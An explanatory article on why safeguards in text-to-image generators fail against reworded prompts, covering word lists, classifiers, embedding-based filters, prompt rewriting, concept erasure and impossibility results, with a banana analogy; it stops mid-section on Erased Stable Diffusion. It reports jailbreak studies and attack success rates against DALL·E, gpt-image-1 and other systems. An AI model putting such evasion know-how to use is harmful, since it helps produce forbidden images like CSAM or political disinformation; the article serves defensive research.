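# Why safeguards in image generators fail when requests are reworded, and which safeguards hold up better

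## How an image generator works and where its safeguards sit

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Anyone can download the files for some generators, such as Stable Diffusion, while OpenAI's DALL·E and the later image models in ChatGPT run only on the company's servers. Providers forbid some pictures, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and sexual images of real people made without their consent. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a generator from delivering a forbidden picture.

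Many safeguards check the wording of a request. This is fast and takes little computing power, but people can ask for the same picture in many ways, and a filter that catches one wording may miss another that still leads the generator to draw the forbidden thing. Whether this happens depends on what each part of the system processes, so it helps to follow a single request from start to finish. As a harmless example, imagine a service that forbids only pictures of bananas.

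### From prompt to picture

Much of the research on safeguards concerns diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) divides such a generator into a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder.

Suppose a user asks the service for a banana on a wooden table, and no filter intervenes. The text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. The generator then works only with these numbers, so a sentence that describes the fruit without naming it can steer the picture much as the word "banana" would, if the encoder gives the two similar embeddings.

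The generator starts from random noise. To save computation, it works on a compressed version of the picture, which the autoencoder later expands. At each step, the denoising network uses the noisy version and the embedding to predict which part is noise. The system removes some of that noise and repeats the step. Developers train the network on captioned pictures. They add a known amount of noise to a picture, have the network predict that noise, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error.

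Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, changed the training slightly. In a random share of the training steps they withheld the description (in their experiments a category label, such as a breed of dog) and put a blank in its place. One network thereby learns to predict the noise both with and without a description. When it draws, the system computes both predictions at every step and combines them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) writes the combination as

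ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the description (for a text-to-image model, the embedding of the prompt), ∅ is the blank, each ε is a prediction of the noise, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the two ∅ terms cancel, leaving only the prediction with the prompt. A larger s exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the network predicts 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it for one number in the compressed picture, then at s = 3 the system uses 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.9.

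The reasoning behind this comes from Bayes' rule, which makes p(c|z), how well a prompt fits a picture, proportional to p(z|c) / p(z), the probability of the picture given the prompt divided by its probability without one. The two noise predictions approximate the slopes of the logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed, so removing the guided noise moves the picture toward ones that fit the prompt better. In effect the generator contains a rough classifier for whatever the prompt describes, though Ho and Salimans point out that with real networks the difference between the two predictions is not in general the gradient of any classifier. The gain in quality is large. For one generator that draws from category labels, a guidance scale of 1.5 cut the FID, a measure of how far generated pictures lie from real ones, from 9.62 to 2.27.

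Once the noise is gone, the autoencoder expands the result into a full image, and there is finally a finished picture to inspect.

Newer generators are often part of a chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E, a diffusion model, with GPT-4o's built-in image generation, which is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. Other designs still use diffusion for the picture. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes hybrids that run diffusion either in the same network as the text or in a separate decoder, which is commonly a model like Stable Diffusion, according to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026). In these systems, a full language model interprets the request, often with earlier messages and uploaded pictures as context, and can refuse before any drawing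 starts. It can probably also understand far more roundabout descriptions than a small text encoder can, so more harmful requests could get past a simple filter placed in front of it.

### Where the safeguards sit

| Safeguard | Place on the path | What it works on | What it has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before training | Training pictures and captions | Later prompts, and what the model will combine from permitted parts |
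| Concept erasure | After training, inside the model | The model's internal numbers (its weights) | Wordings that the erasure did not cover |
| Refusal by a chat model | Before drawing starts | The conversation | The picture that would result |
| Prompt filter | Before drawing starts | The prompt or its embedding | The picture that would result |
| Output classifier | After drawing ends | The finished picture | Consent and other facts outside the picture |
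| Hash matching | Uploads, training sets, pictures in circulation | A picture's fingerprint and a list of known ones | Any picture that is not on the list |

The owner of the banana service could start by deleting every picture of a banana from the training data, but finding them all is hard. In a 2024 report on synthetic content, the US standards agency NIST notes that the developers of LAION-5B, a widely used set of captioned web pictures, tried to remove sexual and harmful material, but that some child sexual abuse material remained. Even a perfect search may not be enough, because generators combine things they learned separately. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to combine the two, so Creţu and colleagues tested removing all images of children from the training data, not only abuse images.

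Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Its advantage is that there is no separate filter for a user to switch off. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which proposes a different defence, states that erasure often carries over poorly to paraphrased prompts, tends to remove the concept incompletely, and can damage unrelated permitted concepts, because a network stores its concepts in entangled form. For example, a model altered to stop drawing bananas may still draw one when the prompt describes it in other words, and may draw lemons less well than before.

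A prompt filter can be a word list, a trained classifier or a language model. NIST notes that word lists work poorly for words with both harmless and harmful meanings. Classifiers are more flexible, but *AEIOU* (2024) points out that a general text classifier's boundaries only loosely match how the generator interprets prompts. Some filters therefore check the embedding from the generator's own text encoder. One of these, GuardT2I, which *SafeGuider* (2025) describes, converts the embedding back into ordinary language and checks that text for forbidden intent. Such filters use the same embedding as the denoising network, but they still have to predict what image it will produce.

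An output classifier checks the finished picture, so it can detect a plainly visible banana however the request was worded. *AEIOU* points out that the provider must spend the computation for the whole image before it can block anything. Some rules also depend on facts that are not in the picture. NIST gives the example of rules on intimate images, which depend on whether the person agreed, and the image seldom shows that.

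Hash matching uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the image. The service compares this fingerprint with those of known forbidden images. The method is well suited to checking uploads and training sets. A newly generated image is not on any list, so hash matching can only limit its spread after someone has confirmed that it is forbidden and shared its fingerprint.

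A large provider can combine several of these safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* described filtering the training data, using a language model to check for policy violations before an image is generated, and monitoring both the inputs and the finished image.

### What counts as prompt obfuscation

Prompt obfuscation means wording a forbidden request so that a filter does not recognise it but the generator still draws it. At the banana service, a user is obfuscating if they describe the fruit's shape, colour and peel without naming it in order to get past the word list. If the description is so roundabout that the generator draws a yellow boat, the filter has missed the request, but the safeguards have not failed in practice because the user did not get a picture of a banana.

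Suppose an image generator must not show bananas, and a user asks for a bowl of tropical fruit. The picture could easily include bananas, though the user may be just as happy with mangoes. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) note in *DiSCO*, a paper on a defence that rewrites prompts, that harmless-looking text can accidentally lead to harmful pictures. No prompt filter can handle such cases well, because blocking every request for a fruit bowl would mostly affect innocent users. An output classifier, or a generator that draws mangoes instead, works better.

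A user may also get a forbidden picture by asking for it plainly, for example by typing "a banana" when pictures of bananas are forbidden. The word list may have a gap, or the provider may never have installed a filter. The user hasn't bypassed a safeguard in this case, and the remedy is to add the missing check. Reports of forbidden pictures often leave unclear whether a check was missing or a working filter was evaded. The difference matters because the success rate of plain requests is weak evidence of how well a working filter handles reworded ones.

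*Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) uses "implicitly adversarial" for prompts that appear benign but trigger unsafe or biased pictures, whatever the user intended. That grouping makes sense for a provider deciding what to fix, but it would be a poor guide to whether to suspend someone's account, because it doesn't separate deliberate attempts from accidents.

### Closed services and open-weight models

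A closed service is a generator that people can use only through its provider's servers. The provider can check every request and picture, update its filters quickly, and block users who repeatedly try to get around them. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and change. Its developer does not receive users' requests and cannot recall the files.

How well a safeguard works can depend on who runs the image generator. If a hosted service has an excellent output classifier, users can get around it only by finding pictures that it misjudges, whereas anyone who runs a downloadable model can leave out the classifier that comes with it. NIST observes that open-source image packages include prompt filters less often than hosted services do, and that users can bypass those filters more easily. A filter in such a package may still work for people who use the package unmodified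 or want to avoid certain pictures themselves, but it does little to stop a determined person.

Training-data filtering and concept erasure seem well suited to open-weight models because they travel with the files, but the owner of a downloaded copy can train it further to add the missing concept. Users of a closed service normally cannot do that, although Creţu and colleagues point out that some providers sell further training as a service. Whether a model is open or closed in practice depends more on who controls the computer than on which model it is. A company that hosts an open-weight model behind its own filters is running a closed service for its customers, but those filters don't protect copies of the model running elsewhere.

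### Measuring whether a safeguard works

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that produce a forbidden picture. If testers send the banana service 200 reworded requests and get 30 bananas, the rate is 15%. Zhang and colleagues tested their defence on eight generators and protected versions of them, using four published sets of hostile prompts, and the average rate fell from 32.9% to 18.8%.

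For detectors, such as output classifiers, the usual measures are these:

- Recall is the share of forbidden items that the detector catches.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact forbidden.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the detector wrongly flags.

Precision depends heavily on how common the forbidden items are. Suppose the banana service draws a million pictures, of which 1,000 contain a banana, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 950 bananas but also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 pictures, so its precision is only about 9%. On a test set where half the pictures contain bananas, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%. In 2025 OpenAI reported a recall of 97% and a precision of 80% for a classifier that recognises photorealistic children, which it had tuned to treat doubtful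 cases as children. More than a quarter of the test images showed such children. Where they are rarer, precision would probably be lower.

All of these figures depend on a person or program deciding what counts as forbidden. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this the judge and stress that it is only a stand-in for the rule people care about. Zhang and colleagues used NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, both to choose which pictures their defence should redo and to score the result. A picture that NudeNet wrongly passes therefore counts as safe both before and after the defence is applied. The improvement may well be real, but it was measured by NudeNet's standard.

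Automatic and human judges sometimes disagree about which images are harmful. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public contest to find prompts that lead to harmful pictures, collected over 10,000 pairs of prompt and picture. Of the images that people considered harmful, machines had labelled 14% as safe. *Bridging the Scale Gap*, which studies implicit prompts, argues that automated methods lack the social and linguistic knowledge to detect subtle failures, while human testers, who have it, are too expensive to use at scale. Recognising an object is easier for a detector than recognising that a picture is offensive because of a local custom or who is standing next to whom.

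People also disagree with each other. *Just a strange pic* (2025) studied the comments that annotators wrote to explain their labels for 1,000 pairs from the *Adversarial Nibbler* collection. It argues that fixed categories hide disagreement and differences in how people understand harm. Even with the banana rule, two careful people could disagree about whether a plantain or a banana-shaped telephone counts, and their answers would change the attack success rate.

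A judge's mistakes distort the measured rate of forbidden pictures most when a safeguard works well. Suppose a judge misses 14% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 2% of permitted ones (the 2% is invented for the example). If 10% of attempts produce a forbidden picture, the measured rate is 0.86 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%, or 10.4%. If only 0.5% do, the measured rate is about 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and most of the pictures flagged are false alarms.

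### The effect of repeated tries

A low attack success rate sounds reassuring, but users can try again. Let r be the chance that one try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − r, and if the tries are independent, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

To reach a chosen chance a, a user needs the smallest n for which this is at least a. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − r). For a = 0.95:

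| Chance per try (r) | ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.4 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 298.1 | 299 |

For small r, the number of tries needed is close to 3 / r, so making each try ten times less likely to succeed raises that number roughly tenfold. Creţu and colleagues, who use this formula in their study of training-data filtering, convert tries into time by multiplying them by the time it takes to draw and check one picture. At ten seconds each, 14 tries take a little over two minutes and 299 take about fifty. Fifty minutes is not much of an obstacle on a private computer, where nobody monitors the requests, but in a closed service it means hundreds of failed requests from one account, a pattern the provider can notice and act on.

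The formula also shows why comparing success rates from different tests is risky. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that some studies count a single try per request and others count the best of several. With r = 0.2, the success rate against the same safeguard is 20% in a test that allows one try and 96% in a test that allows 14.

Independence is a strong assumption. The banana service would have an average success rate of 1% if every reworded prompt worked 1% of the time, but also if one prompt in a hundred always worked and the rest never did. Repeating a single prompt 299 times would very probably produce a banana in the first case, but would usually fail every time in the second. The odds are the same in both cases only for a user who picks a new prompt at random for each attempt. Something similar happened when Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to a language model and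 varied how random its answers were. The average success rate of a single try stayed mostly the same, while the rates for individual prompts changed a great deal.

The same caution applies to stacking safeguards. If a prompt filter lets through 20% of reworded banana requests, and an output classifier then misses one banana in twenty, the chance per try falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the number of tries rises from 14 to 299. That calculation holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. A strange wording may well produce a strange-looking picture that the classifier is also more likely to miss, and then the classifier adds less protection than calculated.

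## Prompt filters in DALL·E and other services, and why reworded requests get through

The 20% in that example was only an illustration. *SafeGuider* compared real filters on several collections of hostile prompts, and the share that got past a filter ranged from almost none to 99%. Much of this variation comes from how the filter works. A filter can be a list of forbidden words, a classifier trained on labelled prompts, or a language model that judges what the user wants, and many services combine them.

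### Word lists

A word list blocks any prompt that contains one of its entries. The check takes very little computation, and the reason for a block is easy to see. The banana service's list stops "a banana on a wooden table", but it also stops "a banana-yellow raincoat" and lets through a description of the fruit that never uses the word. The provider can add the Spanish and Hindi words for banana, but each entry covers only one more wording, and some will block harmless requests.

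OpenAI's DALL·E 2 used such a list, according to *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025), which worked out the design of the DALL·E filters from the outside. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai appeared to use such lists too. It also measures how much a list depends on exact words.

One test of a blocklist used harmful prompts written by a language model, each naming one of the 578 concepts on the list, and paired each with a harmless near-copy. Since half the prompts were harmless, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The blocklist classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly when the harmful ones named the concept, and 54.9% when a synonym replaced it.

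### Trained classifiers

A text classifier learns from prompts that people or programs have labelled as permitted or forbidden. It scores each new prompt, and the service blocks those that score above a threshold the provider chooses. If the training examples describe bananas in many ways, the classifier will probably catch some descriptions it has never seen, and it can learn that the raincoat is harmless. It does worse on prompts that are unlike its training examples.

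*SafeGuider* tested several filters on the same prompts. The table below includes hand-written sexual prompts from online communities, machine-made sexual prompts, and harmless prompts that are ordinary picture captions. The last two filters in the table use the generator's embedding of the prompt.

| Filter | Hand-written prompts missed | Machine-made prompts missed | Harmless captions blocked |
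|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 70.2% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 82.0% | 35.3% | 0.15% |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0% | 63.0% | 1.25% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 14.7% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 11.0% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

The commercial classifiers rarely block innocent requests but miss most of the hand-written prompts, probably partly because of where the threshold is set. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports how often a classifier scores a random forbidden prompt higher than a random permitted one, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. OpenAI's classifier did so 92% of the time on sexual prompts from the same hand-written collection. The two tests are not identical, but together they suggest that the classifier gave most of these prompts higher scores than harmless ones, but not high enough to block them. A lower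 threshold would catch more of them but also block more innocent requests.

A hostile prompt that gets past a filter does not always produce a forbidden picture. For text filters, *SafeGuider* counted every hostile prompt that got through as a success for the attacker, whatever the generator would have drawn. *InGuard* (2026), a study of a newer defence from the Chinese company Alibaba, ran prompts from the hand-written collection through five recent open-weight models without any filter, and only 3% to 16% of the prompts produced pornographic pictures. *SafeGuider* had found rates of 60% and 65% on two older models, though it judged the pictures differently. The 91% in the table therefore overstates how often a user would get a forbidden picture, by an amount that depends on the generator.

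### Language models that judge intent

A word list won't block a request for "the fruit that a cartoon monkey is peeling", because the request contains no listed words, but a language model can identify the fruit as a banana. It can also distinguish a request for a banana from one for a banana-coloured sofa. Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 passed each prompt through a language model, which revised it to improve the picture and filter out harmful content.

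Liu and colleagues tested a language model with seven billion parameters as a filter. It correctly classified 76.4% of the prompts that used synonyms, far more than the word list did. It did worse than the list on prompts that named the concept, classifying 74.7% of them correctly. It took 0.383 seconds per prompt. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so these accuracies probably understate what a current one can do.

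A language model that checks prompts still makes errors, even if it understands requests better. Like any check on the prompt, it can't predict when the generator will add something unrequested, such as a banana. Chat models also refuse some harmless requests.

### Why the filter misses what the generator draws

The usual explanation for these failures is that the filter and the generator are different models that interpret the same text differently, and that many wordings can lead to the same picture. The user needs only one wording that the filter doesn't recognise.

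Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference in interpretation the filter-generator discrepancy. They write A_F(x, c) for how recognisable a concept c is to the filter in a prompt x, and A_G(x, c) for how recognisable it is to the generator. A rewording x′ exploits the discrepancy when

A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

In the banana service, the filter therefore no longer detects the banana, but the generator still draws it. Developers train the filter to classify requests and the text encoder to represent what a picture should contain. The two models often differ in size as well. *InGuard* points out that services need quick answers, which pushes them toward compact text classifiers that capture less of a request's meaning.

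But a more capable filter can also interpret a prompt differently from the generator. Villa and colleagues found discrepancies between DALL·E 3's language model and the embedding from CLIP, the model whose text encoder guided image generation. The language model was very likely better at understanding sentences, but the filter needed to predict how the encoder would interpret the prompt, including any errors the encoder would make.

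Many wordings lead to the same picture, but far fewer than a word list would let through. Rewording that keeps a filter from recognizing a concept often keeps the generator from recognizing it too. In one test by Li and colleagues, about 75% of the reworded prompts passed a small text classifier. According to one automatic judge, only 43% of all the prompts produced a forbidden picture on the first try with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only 19% did with the later Stable Diffusion XL.

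Reworded prompts can also stop working when the generator changes. *InGuard* tested five recent models with a published set of machine-made prompts that had been tuned against older versions of Stable Diffusion. These prompts produced pornographic pictures 1% to 26% of the time, compared with 31% to 77% for plain descriptions based on real images.

A harmless example from the same study suggests the same thing. The study's rules forbid five cartoon characters, including the robot cat Doraemon, but permit lookalikes such as "a round blue robot animal without ears". An automatic judge flagged at most 3.2% of the pictures from any group of permitted prompts, so loose descriptions seldom produced a forbidden character. Fuller descriptions might do so more often.

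The third reason is that users can try many times. If a filter misses 1% of wordings and the generator draws the forbidden thing from 30% of those, a single try succeeds 0.3% of the time, but a user with 100 independent wordings has a 26% chance of at least one success. A closed service could detect that user from the blocked requests, but this protection is weaker against someone who can prepare wordings elsewhere. Li and colleagues, for example, prepared their prompts without sending any requests to the target systems.

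### Success rates in jailbreak studies

Researchers call an attempt to get around a model's safeguards a jailbreak. Villa and colleagues found that forbidden requests could get through DALL·E 3 because its language model and image model were mismatched, and because its safeguards covered some languages less well than others. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 74.47% for requests reworded in ordinary language on Gemini, Qwen 2, Sora and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li and colleagues tested six combinations of filter and generator and one commercial service. Their average success rate on the six combinations was 29.2% or 33.3%, depending on which automatic judge they used.

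The 74% is a maximum, so it should not be taken as the rate for Gemini or Sora. It also depends on how many pictures are generated per prompt. Mustafa and colleagues count a prompt as successful if at least one of its pictures is forbidden and gets past the checks, and they generated four per prompt in their comparison with earlier attacks. If the four pictures were independent, 74% per prompt would correspond to about 29% per picture. But their prompts required no special software or access to the model, so the result is more worrying than a similar rate from a specialist's program.

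### A test with political images

*PC²* (2026) examined misleading pictures of real politicians, which could serve as propaganda, rather than the sexual and violent images usually tested. The researchers wrote 240 prompts about 36 public figures, describing scenes such as an elected leader holding an extremist symbol. They submitted the prompts to OpenAI's image model gpt-image-1 through the web interfaces of three chat models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

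Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that none of the 240 prompts got through when written in plain English. The safeguards clearly covered this kind of picture, so any later success came from evading them, not from a missing check. After rewording, the success rate rose to as much as 86% on one interface and to 68% and 76% on the other two. All three used the same image model, so the differences probably come from the chat models or the checks around them.

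A cruder version of the rewording succeeded less than 32% of the time on every system. The high rates therefore apply to a prepared attacker, and an ordinary user who tries a few variations would probably do much worse. Success also depended on the type of scene. Prompts about political symbols succeeded more than 87% of the time on one system, while prompts about actions or statements succeeded less often, though still more than 50% of the time on the most restrictive system. The weakness was not limited to one country's politics, as rates were often above 80% on at least one system for leaders from the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.

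*PC²* notes that political disinformation works only if viewers recognise the person. The success rates suggest that this requirement gave public figures little protection against these prompts, even though a prompt vague enough to pass the filter could easily produce a stranger's face.

Pictures like these are hard to filter because the harm comes from combining elements that are harmless on their own. Suppose the banana service lifts its ban and forbids only pictures of the town's mayor stealing a banana. A rule that blocks any prompt containing both "mayor" and "banana" would also block a picture of the mayor opening a fruit market with bananas on display. To avoid this, the filter has to identify the person, the object and the action, and rewording can obscure any of these.

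An image classifier has the same problem. It can detect nudity from the picture alone, but here it would need to recognise the mayor's face and distinguish stealing a banana from buying one. Even a correct description of the picture might not be enough to decide whether to block it, because a politician may appear beside an extremist symbol in propaganda or in an illustration of a museum visit.

The researchers also tested a defence that translated every prompt into the language most closely tied to its political subject, which cut the success rate to between 14% and 18%. That is a large improvement, but a user would still have a 95% chance of success within 16 to 20 attempts, if attempts were independent. A strict system instruction (a standing order to the chat model) stopped every attempt. It also blocked ordinary political requests and, in some cases, every harmless prompt in the test,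 Help Net Security reports.

### Filters that use the generator's own embedding

When a filter misses requests because it processes prompts differently from the generator, one remedy is to base the filter on the generator's own representation of the prompt. Latent Guard, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this while keeping the convenience of a word list. The generator's text encoder turns the prompt and each listed concept into embeddings. A small trained network then compares them, giving more weight to the parts of the prompt relevant to the concept. The filter blocks the prompt if it is close enough to any listed concept.

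The network learns from groups of three: a concept, a prompt that contains it, and a near-copy that does not. For the banana service, these could be "banana", "a monkey eats a banana" and "a monkey eats a mango". Training moves the first two closer together and pushes the third away. Without the near-copies, the filter's score for separating harmful from harmless prompts fell from 0.914 to 0.607 (0.5 is chance) when tested on synonyms.

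Latent Guard correctly classified 82.8% of the prompts with synonyms, compared with 54.9% for the word list and 76.4% for the language model. It added about a millisecond per prompt. Each concept on its list covers many more wordings than an entry in a word list does. The provider can add concepts without retraining the filter, but has to think of them first. When Liu and colleagues removed half the concepts, accuracy on another collection of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

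GuardT2I, also from 2024, translates the embedding into ordinary language and runs two checks on the result. One looks for forbidden words, so a roundabout description of a banana may be translated as "a banana" and fail. The other compares the translation with the original prompt and flags a large difference as suspicious. Averaged over six collections of hostile prompts, GuardT2I scored 96.8% on the threshold-free measure described above, ahead of OpenAI at 91.5%, AWS at 87.5% and Microsoft at 77.2%.

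Yang and colleagues argue that GuardT2I is hard to evade even for someone who knows how it works. A successful prompt would have to resemble its translation, contain no forbidden words in that translation, and still make the generator produce the forbidden picture. These requirements conflict, and the prompts that did get past GuardT2I tended to produce much poorer pictures.

However, GuardT2I can also block many harmless prompts. In the comparison by *SafeGuider*, it blocked 48% of the harmless captions in the table and 73% of those in a second collection. An embedding does not preserve every detail of a prompt, so when GuardT2I converts it back into text, the wording of a harmless caption may change and look suspicious. The good average score does not reflect this problem, though a different threshold might reduce it.

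SafeGuider's own filter uses only the part of the embedding for the marker at the end of the prompt, where the text encoder gathers the meaning of the whole text. A small network turns it into a safety score. The filter missed far fewer hostile prompts than the commercial classifiers and blocked very few harmless ones. This supports the idea that a shared interpretation helps, but SafeGuider's network was also trained on roughly 8,500 hostile prompts for image generators, whereas the commercial classifiers were general-purpose tools, so some of the advantage may come from the training examples. *AEIOU* warns that robustness against one family of attacks does not imply robustness against another.

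*InGuard* applies the same idea to newer generators, whose text encoders are much larger. It averages the embeddings of the words in the prompt, and a small network scores the result for pornography, gore and protected characters. The generator has to compute these embeddings anyway, so the filter can use a large model's understanding of the prompt with little extra computation. Combined with a check partway through image generation, it kept 97.9% to 98.8% of results safe on five models. It interfered with harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than separate prompt and image classifiers did. The training and test prompts were produced by the same process, though from different source images, so a user who deliberately looks for gaps would probably get past the safeguards more often than these figures suggest.

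A common reply to the pessimistic explanation is that a filter as capable as the generator would close the gap. Given these results, that seems largely right for recognisable things, such as a banana or a cartoon character, provided that the filter interprets the prompt in the same way as the generator. It is less convincing for political scenes, where the filter may correctly identify everyone in the picture but still have to classify the scene as propaganda or not. Interpreting the prompt correctly also does not help when the generator adds something that the user never mentioned.

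### Rewriting the prompt instead of refusing it

A filter that only blocks requests frustrates people who would have accepted a small change, such as mangoes in their fruit bowl. Some defences therefore change the request instead. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes POSI, a small language model trained to turn harmful prompts into safe ones, but notes that it was meant for openly harmful prompts and not for ones designed to evade safeguards.

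*InGuard* edits the embedding instead of the words. It blocks the worst prompts outright, but for less serious ones it estimates how strongly each word contributes to a forbidden concept and removes part of that contribution. If p is the embedding of a word and p̂ is the same embedding without the forbidden part, the generator receives

p̃ = (1 − γ) · p + γ · p̂

γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for words that seem more closely tied to the concept. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the first measures how banana-like the word is. A word with embedding (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) if γ is 1, and (1.5, 4) if γ is 0.5. Because the scale is gradual, a small difference in the estimate doesn't decide whether a word stays intact or loses its meaning.

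DiSCO, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, needs no access to the generator's internals. If an image classifier flags the first picture the system generates, a language model proposes words to add to the end of the prompt. DiSCO generates a quick test picture for each proposal and compares it with human-labelled examples taken from 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures by the same system. The score is half the average similarity to the safe examples minus half the average similarity to the unsafe ones. DiSCO keeps the four highest-scoring candidates, adds another word or part of a word, and repeats this until it has added twelve.

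DiSCO makes 180 test pictures for each flagged prompt. Each takes only four denoising steps, but that still adds 720 steps before the final picture. The attack success rate fell by 37.3% on average for generators without other defences, and by 52.5% for those that already had one. On harmless captions, a standard measure of how well the picture matches the prompt fell by about 5%. The added words sometimes change the subject of the picture. Zhang and colleagues mention that these words can bring in characters such as the Minions, which are common in training data.

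Zhang and colleagues compared DiSCO with adding random words, using 340 prompts whose first picture was unsafe. After random additions, 73.2% still gave an unsafe picture, compared with 63.1% with DiSCO's usual settings. Most of the improvement came from adding any words and drawing again, and DiSCO's careful search contributed another ten percentage points.

DiSCO also works only after an image classifier has detected the problem. At that point the service could withhold the picture instead. That would have brought the measured attack success rate in this test to zero, because the same classifier did the scoring. DiSCO is therefore more useful for giving innocent users an acceptable picture than for stopping determined ones. A service that uses it would still need to check the new picture.

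### What theory says about perfect filters

Two theoretical papers examine whether a filter could ever be complete. Both are about language models, but people sometimes cite such results as proof that all filtering is hopeless.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter that had to judge any program a user might submit would face this problem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and accept inputs of limited length.

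The second result does apply to texts of limited length, and concerns filters on a model's output. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code on request, that the user may be able to decode the answer when the filter cannot, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded. Suppose the filter permits text A and forbids text B. Some reversible code turns B into A, so any output of A could be an encoded B, and the filter must forbid A too. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so a consistent filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

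Glukhov and colleagues state that this does not prove that filtering inputs is impossible. It also applies poorly to pictures. An image generator usually can't apply an exact code to its output, and many pictures are forbidden because of what a viewer sees in them. Their practical advice does apply to image generators. They recommend treating this as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of expecting a classifier to solve it alone.

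Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address prompt filters directly. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a fixed amount of step-by-step computation. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it. Informally, the theorem says:

For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of hostile prompts that can make it give harmful answers, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from the innocent ones.

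The proof uses a harmful request hidden in a puzzle, which is itself encoded in the many small choices made in writing an innocent-looking text. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but a faster filter does not, so it can't distinguish the text from ordinary text.

Ball and colleagues defend the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model. They argue that if the filter were equally powerful, the provider could use it in place of the model, and would also have to ask how to make the filter itself trustworthy. The first argument is weaker for image generators, because a language model that judges prompts cannot necessarily draw pictures. A provider may therefore have good reason to run a filter that understands text better than the generator does.

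The theorem shows that some model exists for which every faster filter fails. It does not show that Stable Diffusion or DALL·E is such a model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. A conventional text encoder processes a prompt in one short, fixed computation, so it cannot solve a long puzzle. The theorem also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals, whereas Latent Guard, GuardT2I and InGuard all use the generator's embedding. A chat model that reasons at length before drawing comes closer to the theorem's conditions, because it may do far more computation than its filter.

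Ball and colleagues reply that vulnerabilities that look artificial can become real, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that cost more than 60 million dollars. They also extend their results to filters that rewrite prompts and filters that check outputs. Their result on output filters covers cases where harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan with hidden discrimination. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognize.

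## Erased Stable Diffusion and why a deleted concept can return

Prompt filters leave the generator unchanged, so a request that gets past the filter can still produce a banana. Concept erasure changes the generator itself. If the banana service's model could not draw bananas, the wording of a request would no longer matter. Downloaded copies of the model would also keep the change, whereas anyone who ran the first version of Stable Diffusion could switch off the image filter that came with it.

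A developer could remove the forbidden pictures from the training data, but would then have to train the model again, which took 150,000 hours of graphics processor time for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which needs far less computing. It alters a finished model and needs only the name of the concept to be erased. Later tests showed that ESD can be circumvented, although the paper had stated that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The reason has much to do with which parts of the model ESD changes.

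### How Erased Stable Diffusion works

The developer starts with two copies of the generator. One stays frozen. The other learns to predict noise differently when the prompt names the forbidden concept. Its training target is

ε_new(z, c) ← ε_old(z, ∅) − η · [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z, ∅)]

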